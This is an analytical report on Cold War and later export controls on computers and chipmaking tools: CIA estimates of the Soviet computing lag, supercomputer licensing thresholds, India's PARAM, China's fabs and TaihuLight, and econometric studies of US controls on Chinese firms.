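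The scandal made enforcement stricter but didn't reverse the general trend toward looser controls. The trade act that punished the companies also narrowed American controls to technology with clearer military uses, as relations with Mikhail Gorbachev's government improved. CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union ended. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government decides for itself what to sell.

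## How far Soviet computing fell behind, and why

Smuggling and illegal sales mattered only as far as they changed what Soviet industry could make. American intelligence analysts could estimate fairly well how far Soviet computers lagged by comparing them with Western ones, but they could only guess how Soviet computers would have turned out if the West had sold freely or let nothing through.

### One Soviet computer for every twenty American ones

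Soviet scientists devised electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet factories did not keep up. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970 and the United States about 16,000. Between 1955 and 1969 the totals were about 5,200 and 90,000. Soviet factories were still building machines from individual transistors, while most modern American computers already used integrated circuits. The Mir-1, a small Soviet computer, cost 50,000 roubles, while Hewlett-Packard sold a machine that could do nearly the same job for about $5,000.

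Soviet output was growing fast, by about 21% a year in value between 1965 and 1969, which was slightly faster than American output. If the number of machines had kept rising at that rate, Soviet factories would still have needed about 16 years to reach the American output of 1970:

years needed = ln(16,000 ÷ 800) ÷ ln(1.21) ≈ 16

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared American and Soviet computing product by product. It put the American lead at three years or more in every field of general-purpose computing, and at about ten years in fast magnetic disks.

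| Product | American lead | Soviet position in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years | 64-kilobit chips, when American and Japanese firms were making 256-kilobit ones |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | 16-bit single chips in small numbers |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years | Copies of Digital Equipment's PDP-11 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years | Most IBM system software released before 1978 in use |
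| Mainframes | 7–8 years | Copies of IBM's System/370 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years | None; the first American one dated from 1976 |
| Fast magnetic disks | About 10 years | A 200-megabyte drive |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years | The recording density IBM had reached in 1966 |

Soviet versions of Intel's microprocessors arrived four to seven years after the originals. The longest delay was for the 8085.

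### What the dates leave out

The analysts measured the lag by dates of first delivery. They could find many of these dates at trade fairs and in catalogues and technical journals, whereas reliable production figures were much harder to get. A first delivery shows that a country can make a product, but it may be a sample that engineers built largely by hand, so it doesn't show that the country can make the product well or in sufficient numbers.

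The CIA thought that counting volume and quality would add several years to the American lead. For mainframes, it estimated that this would add about four years, bringing the lead to 11 or 12. One American market research firm estimated that companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, on fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. Low output also helped to keep Soviet quality low, because chipmakers learn by producing in volume.

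The Soviet Union also lagged far behind in minicomputer production. By the end of 1981, Digital Equipment had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide. In 1979, the makers of the main Soviet copy of the PDP-11 hoped to produce 1,000 machines a year by 1982, once they had solved their problems with yield and reliability. Soviet output came closest to American output in products that nobody makes in large numbers. The Soviet Union built between five and ten Elbrus computers a year from 1979, while Cray Research delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year, although the Elbrus was much less powerful than the Cray.

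The dates may exaggerate the lag in weapons. The armed forces got the best components first, and Soviet designers put new chips into weapons while the chips were still prototypes. A 1983 intelligence estimate, reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), found that the Soviet Union moved computer technology into deployed systems six years faster than the United States on average, which would cancel out the whole American lead in microprocessors.

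Soviet designers could also work around poor quality by paying for extra computers. They put three on each intercontinental missile, where the American Minuteman had one. Individual computers failed during test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard computers. But extra computers could not make up for a lack of speed. The CIA speculated "with reasonable confidence" that the Soviets had cancelled, delayed or scaled back military systems that needed very fast computers, such as missile defence.

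### Nine causes inside the Soviet system

The CIA's 1985 paper lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag, and export controls are not among them. Central planners could not react when a new computer needed different parts, so components ran short. Design institutes worked apart from the factories, which sometimes needed a product redesigned before they could build it. Managers put output quotas ahead of quality and gained little by taking risks on anything new. Secrecy prevented engineers from learning what others were doing, so they duplicated work. Ministries feuded, and factories neglected their customers after delivery. Officials restricted access to computers because they worried that opponents of the regime could use them. Finally, Soviet industry was slow to use computers in design and manufacturing, though this reason is partly circular because poor computers caused the slow adoption.

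According to the 1971 paper, plant managers relaxed quality standards to meet their targets and shipped computers with many defects. The factories offered little service, so customers made their own repairs, which sometimes changed the circuits so that programs written for that model no longer ran. Some models had no common standard to begin with, because workers assembled them by hand and no two were exactly alike. Owners therefore could not rely on programs that others had written, which made each computer less useful to them than the production figures suggest.

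Later studies found little improvement. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reported that thirty ministries had a part in developing and making personal computers. It also found that Soviet managers spent most of their time securing equipment, materials and workers, while American managers spent most of theirs finding out what customers wanted and what new technology could do. Soviet managers had no reason to consult customers, who had to take what they could get.

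The lack of a consumer market also held back the Soviet chip industry. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), the record of a November 1986 conference of business people, academics and officials, notes that defence accounted for only about 7% of the value of chips made in the West. Civilian buyers paid for most of the progress. Soviet industry was organised around military orders and had no comparable source of money or volume.

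The nine reasons are not wholly separate from the embargo. A fab that cannot buy good equipment will also be short of components, whatever the planners do. The 1985 paper predicted that Soviet progress would depend heavily on getting Western and Japanese hardware and software, legally or not. The CIA was also "consistently bearish" about export controls, according to its economist James Noren, whom Merton quotes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. The agency thought that Washington too often failed to get its allies to cooperate and that the Soviets could usually find substitutes within their own bloc. Pentagon officials, who wanted tighter controls, tended to find that the controls mattered more.

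### The memory factory at Yerevan

In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory for plated-wire memory from a Japanese company, and nobody blocked the sale. Plated-wire memory stores data in a thin magnetic film on a grid of wires. It cost about a dollar a bit, when most other kinds cost pennies or less, but it kept its contents when the power failed and resisted radiation well. The American armed forces had used it in the guidance computers of Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

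The contract included enough documentation for the Soviets to build more such plants on their own. This was a turnkey sale, the kind from which Bucy's task force thought a buyer learned the most. The Japanese company handed over the factory in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, in December 1976. It could produce 120 million bits a year, more than the company's plants in Japan.

In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than eight million bits, less than 5% of the 180 million it would have made at full capacity. Eight million bits is one megabyte, an eighth of the largest main memory that a Soviet ES-1060 mainframe could hold. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor-quality metals from Soviet suppliers, not to the Japanese equipment.

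A slow start, common in new factories, could hardly explain a shortfall of more than 95% on its own. The factory worked as designed, but the Soviet economy could not supply it. Refusing the sale would have kept very little memory from the Soviet armed forces in those 18 months. It would also have spared them an expensive investment in plated wire, a declining technology that the Japanese company gave up in the year it delivered the plant.

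Yerevan is a single case, and plated wire depends unusually heavily on metal quality. But Merton collects other evidence that supports the same conclusion. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that many were unused and that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. In 1985 the economist Morris Bornstein concluded that Western technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly, because industry struggled to absorb it.

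### Chips narrowed the gap and computers did not

The best evidence that controls made a difference comes from microelectronics. In 1971 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union was campaigning to buy the means of mass-producing integrated circuits, and that CoCom and American controls had so far kept it from obtaining them. According to the National Intelligence Council, Soviet microelectronics was probably 10 to 12 years behind the West in the mid-1970s. By 1983, after the Soviets had acquired hundreds of chipmaking machines, the lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five years.

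Using the middle of each range and 1975 as the starting date, Soviet chips advanced from the Western level of 1964 to that of 1979 by 1983, making 15 years of progress in eight. According to the intelligence estimate, acquisitions from the West were a major factor. The paper that Gates circulated in 1985 also singled out microelectronics as a field where the lead had narrowed. If foreign equipment and designs accounted for even half of this progress, the embargo had been holding Soviet chip-making back while it worked, and the leaks undid much of its effect.

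There were other causes. The Soviet Union invested heavily in its own military research over the same years, and a follower can usually move faster than the leader because it knows what is possible. Like all these measures, the lag in microelectronics also doesn't capture production volume, since a fab with a few good machines can produce its first chips early and still make very few.

Soviet computers did not catch up in the same way. The 1983 estimate put them five to 15 years behind, and possibly slipping. In 1985 the CIA predicted that the American lead would grow by one to three years in every major computer technology by 1986. The two documents give almost the same figures for chips and similar forecasts for microelectronics and computers, in which the 1983 estimate said the Soviets were unlikely to keep up with the West. The 1983 estimate also reported that the Soviets were narrowing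 the gap in nearly all key military technologies and forecast that the overall gap would narrow further, but it covered everything from explosives to lasers.

Estimates from later in the decade vary with what the analysts counted. Merton cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind, twice the lag in the 1983 estimate. Counting production as well as first samples could account for most of the difference. Participants in the 1986 conference put the lag in information technology at five to ten years or more and expected it to be about the same in 1995.

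### Free trade or a perfect embargo

Any estimate of what the controls achieved has to compare the real Soviet Union with a hypothetical one, and the estimates use different hypotheticals. In 1978 the Pentagon credited controls with part of a lead of two to five years in electronics, but it didn't specify how large a part. Checking that claim would require knowing how Soviet electronics would have developed if the West had sold its computers and chip factories freely. The Pentagon's figure is also hard to reconcile with the lag of 10 to 12 years that intelligence analysts later gave for Soviet microelectronics in the mid-1970s.

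Philip Hanson also compared CoCom with free trade, but only for military technology, and judged that it was "probably" an important constraint. That comparison requires knowing which weapons Soviet designers would have built with better electronics. The missile computers suggest that they could often manage without better electronics, although the missing supercomputers are evidence that this was not always possible. Hanson's "probably" summarizes that evidence reasonably, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect was.

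Claims about what the Soviets gained from stolen technology compare their actual position with where they would have been under an embargo with no leaks. That gap could be many years even if lifting the embargo would have gained them only one or two, because they had already obtained much of what they could use. The comparison with a perfect embargo is the right one for deciding whether to close loopholes, but deciding whether to have controls at all requires a comparison with free trade. American officials in the 1980s often confused the two by using figures about leaks to argue that the controls were valuable.

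In 1971 the CIA wrote that if the Soviet Union could buy modern equipment and know-how, it might by 1975 produce a computer suitable for economic data processing, copied from a machine that American industry had mastered producing in 1964. That implied a lag of 11 years even with Western help. The first computers of the Ryad series, copies of the IBM System/360, appeared between 1971 and 1973, although the controls stayed in place. This suggests that the analysts underestimated what Soviet industry could do without free access, but it doesn't prove that the embargo was useless, because the Soviets did obtain some Western equipment in those years.

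The second figure is more favourable to the controls. In 1987 the CIA cited an estimate that Soviet chip factories would have made more than ten times as many chips if they had used American processes and equipment in the same buildings. CoCom tried to withhold exactly those processes and machines. But a tenfold increase would have closed only part of the gap in microprocessors, where Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The estimate also depends on Soviet managers running the equipment as well as American ones did, which is doubtful given the Yerevan example, so the tenfold figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

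If export controls were the main cause of the Soviet lag in computing, the lag should have been smallest in the products that were hardest to control. Software was very hard to control because, as the CIA pointed out, thousands of shops outside the communist world sold programs, and a novice could duplicate one as soon as the first copy arrived. By contrast, a team of engineers needed one to four years to work out the design of a microprocessor. Yet the Soviets were five to ten years behind in large software systems and four to six in microprocessors. Poor hardware explains some of the software lag, since a good program is of little use on a computer that cannot run it. The rest must come from causes that an embargo could not have created, such as low pay for programmers and the lack of contact between suppliers and users.

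In 1971 the CIA traced the poor quality of Soviet printers, tape drives and card readers to years of neglect in precision mechanics. It noted that Soviet typewriters were also among the most archaic in the world. The West had little reason to restrict typewriter exports, which also suggests that the problem was domestic neglect rather than export controls.

The evidence suggests that controls on manufacturing equipment noticeably slowed Soviet chip-making until the Soviets obtained the equipment anyway, but had much less effect on the overall gap between Soviet and American computing. According to Merton, the CIA's 1986 report judged that controls were only "possibly" a factor even in semiconductors, and put more blame on Soviet production and management. That caution fits mainframes, disks and software well, but it seems excessive for chips, given how fast the lag shrank once foreign equipment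 arrived.

### Whether copying kept the Soviets behind

In 1967 Soviet leaders decided to base their mainframes on the IBM System/360. Copying later spread to minicomputers and microprocessors, and some people came to see it as a cause of the lag. A copier cannot start until the original exists, so its lag has a minimum:

minimum lag = time to obtain the original + time to copy it + time to start production

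The CIA calculated in 1987 that Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production. Relying on copies therefore meant that the Soviet Union would trail the United States by more than three years, even if everything went well. By the time the Soviet version was ready, American firms were selling the successor to the original chip. Participants in a 1986 conference concluded that even a successful follower would probably stay at least one generation behind.

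Soviet procedure encouraged designers to follow Western models. Before officials approved a major project, they compared it with the best Western equivalent, and designers had to repeat the comparison at later stages, so a design with no Western counterpart was harder to justify. Soviet engineers were capable of original work. The CIA's analysts thought the logical design of Soviet computers in 1971 "rather good", and an American firm that examined a Soviet microprocessor in 1978 found evidence of independent design. In the 1980s, Soviet officials worried that relying on Western models would weaken their own research.

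Copying also had advantages in 1967. The Soviet Union had many incompatible computers and few programs, and the System/360 came with the largest collection of software in the world. A common design let Soviet and East European factories share the work. But the Soviets took longer to copy the System/360 than IBM had taken to develop it, which suggests that their main difficulty was manufacturing, and the same factories would have had to build an original Soviet design.

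By these figures, copying explains only part of the Soviet lag. It imposed a minimum delay of three or four years, which accounts for most of the gap in microprocessors but less than half of the gap in mainframes or disks. In the mid-1970s, Soviet chips were so far behind that copying narrowed the gap. Copying made it nearly impossible for the Soviet Union to overtake the West, but the country fell so far behind for other reasons.

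Export controls slowed every step of copying. They made originals harder to obtain and kept out tools and training that would have sped up the start of production. This effect was growing by the late 1980s because, as participants in the CIA's conference found, dense integrated circuits were becoming too difficult to copy from a sample.

A country that designs its own chips avoids the first two delays but still faces the third. Huawei, for example, can design its Ascend processors but struggles to have them made. The participants in 1986 also doubted that the Soviet Union would reform its economy even as far as China already had. Few of the CIA's nine reasons are therefore likely to hold China back today, but a lack of manufacturing equipment could slow it, as it once slowed the Soviet chip industry.

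## Controls on supercomputers and chip tools from 1985 to 2018

Soviet industry had so many other problems that it is hard to tell how much harm CoCom's controls did. India and China, the main targets over the next three decades, are closer to the present case because they traded with the West, sent students to Western universities and could buy most Western electronics freely.

In January 1985 the US Commerce Department stopped controlling exports of the first personal computers, such as IBM's PC-XT. Factories around the world were making them by the million, and nobody could keep track of them. Supercomputers still looked controllable because only American and Japanese firms led the field. Under a 1984 agreement, their governments coordinated sales to third countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover.

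### A limit that doubled every year

At first the agreement applied to a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It worked much like today's total processing performance (TPP), and officials could calculate it from the hardware alone.

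When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Valley after the 1992 election, a Silicon Graphics employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the limit changed after that. From 1996, the figures are for China, India and Russia.

| Announced | Level above which a sale needed a licence (MTOPS) |
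|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1993 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300, or 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, enough to count as a supercomputer under the rules of ten years earlier.

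### When a limit can work

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of where to set the limit. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if some important military tasks require such computers, some hostile country is able to carry out those tasks, and governments can control the machines.

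Together the premises set a range for the limit. The floor is the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can build or can buy without being tracked. The ceiling is the performance needed for the least demanding important military task above that floor. A limit below the floor burdens exporters without keeping hostile countries from getting the computers it covers, and a limit above the ceiling lets those countries buy computers capable of that military task.

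In 1995 the floor came from machines like those of Silicon Graphics. The company sold a two-processor model for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million, and a customer could turn the first into the second by plugging in more boards. Thousands of such machines were in use, many of them sold through dealers. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once a second-hand market had developed. That gave a floor of about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. On the other side, they found one group of military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, including sonar development and some radar imaging, and another at about 10,000, including weather forecasting for military operations. The range for 1995 was therefore:

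4,200 MTOPS < workable limit < 7,000 MTOPS

The limit then in force, 1,500, was well below the floor. A new limit just under 7,000 would have protected the first group of uses, but only until the floor caught up. If the floor rose at a steady rate between the 1996 and 1997 figures, the time from the first of them was:

ln(7,000 ÷ 4,800) ÷ ln(7,600 ÷ 4,800) ≈ 0.8 years

Even a well-chosen limit would therefore have lasted less than two years, so the study recommended a review every year. The Clinton administration set the limit at 7,000 for civilian buyers. Its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was less than half the floor, and some of those buyers got round the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers after the US government refused it licences, and a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine that ended up at a Chinese military institute. American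 diplomats got the Sun machine back, and after two years of negotiation Russia agreed to move the IBM computers to a civilian centre.

The study also found that computing power seldom held back a weapons programme. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, and its scientists thought a 0.8-MTOPS machine would have been just enough. A country copying the aircraft would have had more trouble with the composite materials than with the computing. For advanced nuclear weapons, data from past tests was scarcer than computers. The case for controls was strongest for military systems that had to process sensor data as it arrived.

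Goodman and colleagues nevertheless judged that the Cold War controls on supercomputers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of successful smuggling. Those machines were huge, rare and dependent on the maker's engineers. By 1995 high performance came from microprocessors, nearly all of them made by American firms or their licensees. These few suppliers sold microprocessors in enormous numbers through channels that nobody could watch, which made control harder. AI chips are hard to control for some of the same reasons, but a cluster large enough for frontier training is much more like the old supercomputers.

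Later increases went beyond what the floor required. In August 2002 GAO examined the government's justification for the 190,000 MTOPS limit, which was based on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early that year. Of the ten companies the government had named as makers, only Unisys was producing one. Officials had relied on what the industry told them and had done no formal study of foreign availability. The new limit was also higher than the minimum performance for every military use that McLoughlin and Fergusson list. The most demanding of these, processing signals from towed sonar arrays, started at 120,000 MTOPS.

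The State Department replied that controls no longer worked because countries could link ordinary computers together. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis had found that such clusters did not match a single fast machine. The 1995 study suggests that both departments could be right, depending on the task. Many computers can easily share the work of trying every key to a code. But in one weather forecasting test, a cluster ran four times slower than a single-processor Cray and gained little from having more than eight processors.

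### India's Cray and the PARAM

During the 1980s the United States let India's weather service have a Cray X-MP, on conditions that kept the country's other scientists from using it. India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1987, after struggling to buy foreign supercomputers. In 1991 C-DAC introduced PARAM, a machine that used many ordinary processors in parallel instead of a few very fast ones. A version with 64 processors had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that PARAMs sold for about $350,000, when most Crays cost millions, and that C-DAC had sold 30 of them, including four abroad, by the time Cray returned to the Indian market.

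A later Cray sale to India fell through, and Americans drew opposite lessons from it. In a newspaper report reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the deal a "horror story" for American business and non-proliferation, thinking of the lost sale and the new competitor. Neither he nor Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, disputed that India now had a supercomputer. But Milhollin said that India's having to develop its own "vindicates our policy", because of the trouble it had caused India.

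The refusals probably explain the timing and state funding of India's parallel computers more than the idea of building them. Indian engineers had built a parallel computer with four Intel processors in 1986, before C-DAC existed. Goodman and colleagues cite both the high price of foreign machines and the export conditions as reasons for the Indian effort. As microprocessors became faster, India would very likely have built parallel computers anyway, perhaps later and with less state support.

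With PARAM, India replaced only the last stage of production. The machine's processors were Intel's i860 and the transputer, which the British company INMOS made, and India had no factory that could make anything comparable. Later models used chips from Sun and then IBM. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* reports that C-DAC put IBM processors in a machine capable of a trillion operations a second in 2002, when American rules still restricted imports of complete computers that fast. The United States and Japan had together controlled the supply of traditional supercomputers, but their control did not extend to the parts for a different kind of machine like PARAM.

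The PARAM's peak speed also overstated its practical performance, because programs written for conventional computers had to be adapted to run on many processors at once. C-DAC employed more than a hundred software developers, partly for this work, so the denial still put India at some disadvantage after the PARAM appeared.

The United States then relaxed its policy. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that IBM, with an American licence, installed a computer at the Indian Institute of Science in 1994 that performed 1.4 billion operations a second, and had upgraded it to 5.8 billion by June 1997. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, complained about the return of American suppliers, saying of the Americans, "they don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here." His complaint supports the argument that controls create a protected market for domestic firms. But a decade of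 protection gave India only a modest business assembling computers, and the country remained as dependent on foreign chips as before.

### Chipmaking tools after CoCom

The end of CoCom in 1994 affected controls on chipmaking equipment more than any American threshold did. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, had 33 members, no veto and no named targets. Members agreed to tell one another about certain exports, but this excluded 97% of the electronics on their lists. They also remained free to sell what another member had refused to sell.

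In April 2002 GAO reported that Chinese chip-making was two years or less behind the United States, down from seven to ten years in 1986. GAO compared the smallest features that each country's commercial fabs could make. The last column shows the Chinese figure divided by the American one.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
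| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

By this ratio, China fell further behind until the mid-1990s and did all of its catching up in the following seven years or so. That timing is consistent with both the end of CoCom and the arrival of foreign chipmakers, which GAO considered the direct cause. Five of the eight newest large fabs in China were joint ventures with companies such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors wholly owned the other three, including SMIC. The two explanations overlap, because a foreign company could build a modern fab in China only if governments let it bring in the tools.

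The foreign companies also trained Chinese staff and often helped run the plants. Unlike the Yerevan memory factory, China's new fabs were part of an international industry and could buy their materials from it.

The US government made little effort to stop this. Its agencies approved most licences for chip tools, and the Commerce Department had never checked how Chinese buyers used the American equipment. Officials told GAO that they aimed to keep China two generations, or three to four years, behind the leading edge, and by that standard the policy had failed. The Commerce, Defense and State Departments denied that this was the goal, although Commerce's comments on the draft described limiting certain exports in this way. The government had not studied the foreign availability of chip tools since 1987.

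When the United States refused a sale, a company in another country could make it. In May 1998 the United States stopped the American company Emcore from selling a Chinese research institute in Hebei a machine for depositing layers of compound semiconductors, which can be used in missiles and satellites. The German company Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent machine. Washington formally protested to the German government, but Germany had broken no rule. At another institute, in Beijing, GAO's investigators saw cylinders of two gases that the United States had refused to supply. An official there said the gases came from European and Japanese firms, but GAO did not verify this.

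No other Wassenaar member regarded China's purchases of chip tools as a threat, so even a rule against undercutting might not have lasted. No American company had a monopoly, either. The ten largest toolmakers together made 63% of the world's sales in 2000, and Japanese firms led in lithography. The refusals moved a few orders from American to foreign companies and had no visible effect on China's progress. They are little evidence of what a refusal can do when there is only one seller, as with ASML's EUV machines today.

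GAO also found that Chinese-made tools were not good enough for modern fabs. Access to foreign tools helped China make better chips quickly but left Chinese toolmakers with few customers at the leading edge. The United States tightened its rules on goods for Chinese military users in 2007, but ordinary Chinese fabs kept buying tools abroad. Two decades of fairly open trade probably helped create the dependence on foreign tools that the United States exploited with its October 2022 rules.

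### The Xeon refusal and TaihuLight

Before the present controls, the best-known case of apparent substitution began with Tianhe-2, a supercomputer that China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built with American chips. According to insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China* (2015), it had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators, which makes 80,000 Intel chips. It became the world's fastest computer in June 2013. NUDT planned to double its peak speed to 110 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) during 2015 by adding more of the same parts, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam shocks Intel with a ban on Xeon supercomputers in China*.

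In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence for chips going to certain Chinese supercomputer projects, according to an Intel statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015). The department refused the licence. In February 2015 BIS put NUDT and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying it believed their machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities". Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) predicted that the refusal would stimulate Chinese work on processors.

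The prediction seemed to come true quickly. In June 2016 a new machine at Wuxi, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops on the standard test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's result. It used 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors and no American ones.

The refusal is unlikely to have led to TaihuLight, which appeared only 16 months after the Entity List decision and 22 months after the first notice to Intel. Engineers normally need several years to design a new processor, mass-produce it and build a machine of that size around it. The Sunway designers had already completed one supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight at Jinan, in 2011, using about 8,700 of their earlier SW1600 chips. They belonged to a different organisation from NUDT, and BIS had not listed them in 2015. Work on TaihuLight's processor almost certainly began before August 2014, so the refusal can at most have brought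 it more money and attention.

The refusal's effect is easier to see in Tianhe-2. NUDT kept the Xeons it already had but had to replace the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine entered the world ranking in 2018 with a peak of about 100 petaflops, some three years later and slightly slower than planned. NUDT had announced a Chinese accelerator for the machine in July 2015, so that chip too must have been in development before the listing. But NUDT would have had much less reason to install it without the refusal, which thus gave the chip its first large customer.

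TaihuLight was slower than the older Tianhe-2 on a benchmark that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, because its memory could not keep up with its processors. Its ranking did not reflect this weakness. Goodman and colleagues had criticised MTOPS for the same omission, since a machine can have a high theoretical speed and still perform poorly on many tasks.

American companies dominated the market for fast processors in 2015, and the Entity List covered all of them, so NUDT could not turn to one of Intel's American rivals. Still, the United States had less leverage than it would have had as the only source. A government that wants a few tens of thousands of chips for a prestigious machine can accept slower ones at almost any price, and American rules did not yet stop most foreign foundries from manufacturing Chinese designs. In 2019 BIS listed a designer as well, the Wuxi institute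 behind the Sunway machines. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese entities involved with supercomputers placed on Entity List* quotes BIS's view that this institute, the computer maker Sugon and NUDT, which had lost its supply of Intel chips four years earlier, were leading China's work on the next generation of supercomputers.

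## What firm-level studies find about substitution

TaihuLight is a single case, so it cannot show how Chinese firms usually respond to losing a foreign supplier. In the past few years, economists have studied this question using customs records, company accounts and patent filings. They compare firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that did not, and treat the difference in outcomes as the effect of the export control.

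### The rule of 2007

In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for some fairly ordinary dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would be used for military purposes in China. The rule banned no product outright, but American exporters, especially smaller ones, struggled to work out which Chinese customers had military ties, and many avoided any sale that looked risky.

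*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a change that BIS made while drafting the rule. The draft of July 2006 covered 77 product groups, but BIS dropped 18 of them after companies objected. The 59 groups that stayed controlled included lathes, jet engines, optical fibre, computers and nylon yarn. The dropped groups included textile machinery, diagnostic reagents and optical instruments for inspecting chips. The comparison group is Chinese firms that had imported dropped goods, but no controlled ones, before 2007.

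The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change at importers of controlled goods − change at importers of dropped goods

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patent applications per 100 firms rose from 10 to 18 a year among importers of controlled goods and from 10 to 14 among other firms. The estimated effect of the rule would be 8 − 4 = 4 applications per 100 firms a year. Anything that raised patenting equally in both groups, such as general economic growth, would cancel out.

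The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Their research spending and patenting did move together before 2007, but nobody can check whether they would have kept doing so without the rule. BIS reviewers chose the 18 product groups by looking first at how useful each product was to an army, then at how much of it the United States exported, and then at whether other countries sold it. Firms that bought the more militarily useful goods may have been about to patent more anyway.

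Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis in two ways. The first pairs each affected firm with a single comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record. The second gives more weight to comparison firms whose past resembles that of the affected firms, but it requires complete data for every year, which cuts the sample by about two-thirds. In the table, "significant" means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

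| Outcome for affected importers | Main estimate | With paired firms | With reweighted firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods bought from the United States | −89.5% | Significant | Significant |
| Controlled goods bought from all countries | −55.4% | Significant | Not significant |
| Research spending | +49.1% | Not significant | Significant |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | Significant | Not significant |
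| Applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% | Significant | Weakly significant |
| Other applications | +41.6% | Significant | Not significant |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | Significant | Weakly significant |

The fall in imports is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The comparison firms had by definition bought no controlled goods before 2007, so their purchases could only stay at zero or rise. The affected firms had all bought them at least once, and some would have stopped anyway. The paper also compares products instead of firms, which largely avoids this problem. That analysis also finds that imports of controlled goods fell, but most of its estimates are not statistically significant.

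The results on innovation do not have this flaw. The most reliable is that patent applications related to the controlled goods rose. The increase was statistically significant in every version of the test, though sometimes only weakly. Applications rose from a low base of roughly four a year per 100 firms to between six and seven. Private firms account for the increase, and the sample has too few state-owned firms to show how those responded.

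In the study, Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by 361%, from about two a year per 100 suppliers to about nine. That is roughly 95 extra applications a year across all 1,321 suppliers. Their research spending and other patents did not change significantly.

Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, so they had to assume that a firm selling to an affected importer in 2014 was already its supplier in 2007. Some firms may instead have become suppliers later because they had invented something useful, which would inflate the estimate. The finding that suppliers turned towards the controlled goods is plausible, but the 361% figure is an unreliable measure of how much they achieved.

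### Companies on the Entity List

The 2007 rule withheld particular goods, whereas the Entity List cuts a named company off from nearly everything American. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) measure how listing affects a company's accounts in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They use accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese firms that BIS listed with similar firms that it listed later or not at all.

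Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, cash 51% lower, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. The revenue shortfall grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020. Listing had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which compares a firm's own capital with its total assets.

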